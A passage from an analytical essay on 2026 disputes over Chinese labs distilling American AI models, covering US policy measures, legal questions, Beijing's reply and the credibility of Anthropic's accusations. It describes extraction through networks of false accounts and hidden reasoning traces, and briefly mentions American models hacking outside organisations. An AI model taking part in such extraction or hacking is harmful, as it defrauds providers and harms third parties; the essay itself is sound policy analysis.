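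Still, Anthropic was the only frontier lab that refused to sign an open letter, led by Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang, against restrictions on open-weight models. OpenAI and Google signed it. Amodei agreed with much of the letter but objected to its claim that broad access to powerful models necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He proposed mandatory testing instead, which could keep some open models off the market because a developer can't enforce safeguards on a model that anyone can modify. The number kept out would depend on how strict the tests are.

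### What Washington did

The White House memo of April 23, known as NSTM-4, promised more help for the labs than punishment for copying. Kratsios said the government would share intelligence with American AI companies and help them develop defences, Axios reported. He promised only to explore "a range of measures" to penalise copying, which Uren found underwhelming. The September advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI delivered some of the promised help. The State Department's cable told diplomats to raise copying with other governments, but there is no public sign that any changed its policy as a result.

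Representative Bill Huizenga proposed the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act. According to Bloomberg Government's *US House to Weigh Penalties on AI Model Copying by Chinese Firms* (2026), a draft directed the government to identify copiers in China and Russia and consider sanctions against them. A House committee advanced the bill in April. In mid-November, *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (Hansen, 2026) was still urging Congress to pass it.

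The government could have acted without a new law by using the Commerce Department's Entity List, which names foreign organisations that need a licence to receive American technology. To add a company, officials need only "reasonable cause to believe" that it is involved in activities against American security or foreign policy interests. According to Just Security, the published evidence on DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax probably meets that standard. In mid-June, Reuters reported that the government had planned to list more than 100 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek. The government held back to avoid escalating tensions with Beijing, according to Uren.

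The release of K3 brought the strongest threats. On July 21 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions against Chinese labs that had built their models on "theft". Fedasiuk quotes him saying that the government was "finding watermarks" of American models in many Chinese ones. A watermark that survived training would be much better evidence than account logs, but no official or lab appears to have published one. In mid-October *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reported that the government had still not put any company on the Entity List over copying.

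A listing might not have stopped the copying. The Commerce Department listed Zhipu in January 2025 for helping to modernise China's military, but Anthropic says Zhipu was copying Claude in the summer of 2026.

Senators Bill Hagerty, a Republican, and Andy Kim, a Democrat, proposed mandatory penalties in August. Under the U.S. Senate's *Blocking Large-scale Adversarial Distillation Efforts Act of 2026* (2026), or BLADE Act, the Commerce Department would publish a list of copiers and add them to the Entity List. The president would also have to freeze their property in the United States. The Office of Senator Bill Hagerty (2026) said the bill would "authorize" these penalties, but under its text officials "shall" impose them. The difference may matter little in practice, because the president could waive both penalties by certifying that a waiver was in the national interest. A president who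 wanted a trade deal with China could therefore hold back, as the administration did in June.

The Senate sent the bill to its Banking Committee, according to GovInfo (2026). The committee's chairman, Tim Scott, co-sponsored the bill and was one of the two senators who received Anthropic's letter about Alibaba. The letter may have influenced him, but the House had been working on a similar bill since April.

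Later proposals were narrower. In October two House members introduced a bill that would tell the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to write voluntary guidance on preventing copying, according to *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks* (Johnson, 2026). Another House bill, the China FIREWALL Act, would stop federal agencies from using Chinese models or software built on them. The Senate's version of the annual defence bill would stop the Defense Department from using models made by ten Chinese companies or substantially derived from those companies' models. This ban could cover American products such as Thinking Machines' Inkling, which was trained partly on Kimi's answers.

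The table shows how far the main measures had got.

| Measure | What it does or would do | Latest known position |
|---|---|---|
| White House memo (NSTM-4) | Promises intelligence, help with defences and a study of penalties | Agencies published advice in September; no penalties known |
| State Department cable | Tells diplomats to raise copying with other governments | Sent in spring; no known result |
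| Deterring American AI Model Theft Act | Creates a public list of copiers and allows sanctions | House committee advanced it in April; not law by mid-November |
| BLADE Act | Requires a public list, Entity List additions and frozen property, unless the president waives the penalties | Went to Senate committee in August; no later action known |
| Sanctions over K3 | Would punish Moonshot or other developers | Officials threatened them in July; none known |
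| NIST guidance bill | Creates voluntary standards against copying | Sponsors announced it in October |
| Defence bill, Senate version | Bars the Defense Department from using many Chinese models | Not law by mid-October |
| Rule on overseas computing | Requires licences for Chinese access to large amounts of advanced American computing abroad | In effect since November 19 |

*Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) compared the version of the defence bill that the full House had passed by October with the version that a Senate committee had passed.

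The computing rule is the measure most likely to hurt the labs' Chinese competitors. It closes a way for Chinese companies to use Nvidia chips abroad without importing them. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports, citing people familiar with the matter, that Moonshot expects the usual six months between its major releases to stretch to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing. Amodei had asked for action against such workarounds. But Washington had been tightening chip controls for years before the labs complained of copying, so it might have adopted the rule even without their accusations.

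### Does copying break the law?

A developer that trains a competing model on Claude's answers breaks its contract with Anthropic. Whether it also breaks a law is unsettled, and may depend on how it got the answers.

Just Security calls it a "novel question" whether a model's outputs can be trade secrets. A trade secret has to be secret, and a lab sends ordinary answers to anyone who pays for them. The reasoning traces that copiers extracted in 2026 are a better candidate, because the labs had taken steps to hide them. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American anti-hacking law, may be easier to apply, since it covers unauthorised access and copiers used false credentials. Even then, prosecutors would struggle to bring people in China to trial.

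Copyright probably offers the labs less protection. American law protects only works with a human author, and a model wrote the answers. The labs would also have trouble arguing that training on someone else's text infringes copyright, because they have defended their own training on copyrighted works as fair use.

In May 2025 Benjamin Jensen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, urged Congress to make it a crime to intentionally distil a model in breach of its terms. His proposal suggests that existing law did not clearly forbid this.

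No American lab appears to have sued an accused Chinese developer. Anthropic stressed that Alibaba does business in the United States, so suing it might achieve more than suing a company with no assets there. A lawsuit would let a court examine the evidence and let Alibaba's lawyers challenge Anthropic's logs. Anthropic may have avoided court to protect its detection methods, or because its evidence linking the accounts to Alibaba was weaker than it said.

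The BLADE Act would avoid some of these legal questions by defining a "model extraction attack" to include unauthorised training on a closed model's outputs when the owner's terms specifically forbid it. This would apply even if the customer used its real name and paid in full. Anthropic or OpenAI could therefore decide who risked sanctions by changing its terms or making an exception for one customer.

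The bill counts any foreign company that conducts such an attack as a "person of concern", although its sponsors spoke of foreign adversaries. A French start-up that trained on Claude's answers could technically qualify, while an American one could not. Officials could infer a company's purpose from the volume and pattern of its requests, but honest heavy users produce similar patterns. Officials could not publish a lab's confidential information without its permission, so the public might never learn why they had listed a company.

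Fedasiuk prefers a narrower rule that would sanction labs for industrial-scale fraud, such as networks of false accounts, but not for distillation as such. In his view, if nobody could distil, two or three frontier labs would be protected and every other developer would be harmed. His rule would still cover most of what Anthropic has described, but it would stop frontier labs from turning an ordinary breach of their terms into grounds for sanctions. The NIST bill leaves open where to draw the line, and Johnson notes that NIST would first have to define a distillation attack and separate it from the sharing that open-model developers rely on.

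### Beijing's answer

China's main public response came on July 27, according to China Daily's *US warned over AI sanctions threat* (2026). The Ministry of Commerce denied the charges, complained of a double standard, and cited large American companies that regarded distillation as common practice. CSET, which translated the statement, notes that the ministry rejected the charge while arguing that the practice is widespread in both the US and China.

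The two positions are compatible, since a defendant can deny doing something and also argue that it isn't wrong. But the ministry did not address the false accounts, which are the hardest part of the accusation to defend as common practice. An American developer that trains on the answers of a Chinese open-weight model can usually download the model and run it on its own computers, so it doesn't need to disguise itself. The charge of a double standard is fair when American politicians call distillation itself "theft", but weaker when they object to fraud.

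The ministry also said that nearly 200 American start-ups had urged the US government not to cut off their access to Chinese open models. This shows that American businesses value these models, but it doesn't help establish how Moonshot trained its own.

The ministry threatened to take "all measures necessary" against any action that substantially harmed China's interests, but named none. It does not appear to have announced countermeasures specifically over distillation since then. Just Security expects that any serious retaliation would involve restrictions on critical minerals, because American AI labs sell too little in China for Beijing to hurt them much directly. The administration might hesitate to impose sanctions partly because such retaliation would mainly hurt other American industries, while the labs would get most of the benefit from the sanctions.

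### Pirated books

Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement with authors over pirated books has made it awkward for the company to accuse others of copying. After Anthropic's February post, Elon Musk called the company "guilty of stealing training data at massive scale". Musk runs a competing AI developer, but people with no stake in the dispute have made similar points. Just Security quotes academic commentators who found the complaint ironic.

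Just Security answers that the Chinese developers deliberately used tens of thousands of false accounts to get around access restrictions. It adds that American courts can hold AI labs responsible for copyright infringement, and argues that the government has a security interest in keeping copied abilities away from China's military, whatever the labs have done.

Anthropic's settlement shows that authors do have a legal remedy, but the difference in conduct is smaller than Just Security suggests, because using a pirate library also means getting material without its owner's permission. Anyone who sympathizes with either the authors or Anthropic should probably have some sympathy for the other. Neither complaint establishes whether Moonshot or Alibaba did what Anthropic says. The settlement mainly weakens Anthropic's claim to represent the principle that developers must ask before they train.

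The labs' terms bar American as well as Chinese companies from using their models' outputs to build competing models. A small American company training a rival product poses no obvious threat to national security. The restriction therefore protects the labs' business, and they would probably want it even if China had no AI industry.

### A bad month for any accusation

Critics can point to a political or commercial event close to each of Anthropic's accusations. Its February post came about a month after the chip rules were loosened. Its letter about Alibaba came nine days after it announced its draft share filing, and its September report came less than seven weeks before its public filing.

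But American officials were arguing about chips, trade or AI for most of 2026, so almost any date would have looked convenient. Anthropic also wrote to the senators only five days after the last activity it described, as we would expect if it was reporting something it had just found. The timing does not help us choose between the two readings.

The same goes for the White House memo. Kratsios issued it three weeks before President Trump's visit to China on May 13–15. In its paper *AI Distillation Attacks*, the American AI policy think tank IAPS said it expected export controls to be on the agenda. Kratsios may have wanted something to bargain with, or he may have acted on new intelligence despite the risk to the visit.

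Anthropic also had a political reason to be seen as tough on China. The Pentagon had blacklisted it in February after a dispute over whether the military could use Claude for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons. In July a senior Pentagon official said that no AI company was "more hostile to the warfighter", Axios reported. Warning about Chinese copying gave Anthropic common ground with a government that distrusted it. But officials who distrusted Anthropic had little reason to do it a favour, so their support for its accusations is somewhat more credible than an ally's would be, though they had their own reasons to accuse China.

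The claims also grew as politicians repeated them. Representative Pat Harrigan, a sponsor of the NIST bill, told Johnson that China could "distill and steal" for 5 to 10 percent of what American companies spend. Johnson's article gives no source for that range, and no public experiment supports it. Harrigan's co-sponsor, George Whitesides, said that every month gained on China was a month to build safeguards. Hansen makes a similar argument, based on incidents in which American labs' models hacked outside organisations. This argument for delaying Chinese developers is plausible only if the American labs use the extra time for safety work, which the BLADE Act would not require.

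### Money given up, admissions made

The labs can reply that their position has cost them money. An Anthropic executive put the cost of the ownership rule in the low hundreds of millions of dollars. In October the company acknowledged that its new defences against copying had reduced its API revenue and required a lot of engineering work, according to Zhou. These losses are evidence of sincerity, but they are small beside the company's value. Investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion in May, so a 1 percent change in that valuation was worth almost $10 billion.

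Anthropic's admissions should also be discounted somewhat. According to Zhou, it told investors that its compliance measures had not always worked and that outsiders had got around its controls. That is damaging, but a company selling shares has to disclose serious risks or face lawsuits. Its February admission of how many fraudulent accounts one reseller network had run deserves more credit, because no such rule required it.

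Support from competitors is useful, even though OpenAI and Google also sell closed models and so share Anthropic's interest in discouraging copying. They broke with Anthropic over the open letter in July, so they don't simply support whatever it says about China. OpenAI still had something to gain from its later report on copying, although it had its own logs.

Amodei's opposition to a ban on Chinese open models is harder to explain by self-interest. He acknowledged that a ban would have removed some of Anthropic's cheapest competitors from the American market. But he announced his position when much of the industry was already campaigning against restrictions, and supporting a ban would have angered many of Anthropic's customers. He could also hope that chip controls would slow the same competitors without an unpopular ban.

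In October, Anthropic announced that its newer methods had cut the data copiers collect by 90 to 99 percent. The announcement did not help its lobbying. David Sacks suggested that technical defences like these might reduce the need for the government to step in, Zhou reported. A company that cared mainly about sanctions would have done better to say that its defences were failing. But the announcement came shortly before Anthropic filed to sell shares, when it had good reason to assure investors that it could protect its products.

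Some evidence from the Chinese side suggests that the defences work. The Business Times, citing a person familiar with the matter, reports that Zhipu missed its planned November release of GLM-5.5 partly because of better safeguards against distillation. If that is right, Zhipu was still relying on other companies' models, and American labs gained time by blocking it. But the source is anonymous, and a company that misses a deadline may prefer to blame someone else's safeguards. Despite the delay, Zhipu released a smaller model, GLM-5.4, on November 23, which it says performs as well as models three or four times its size.
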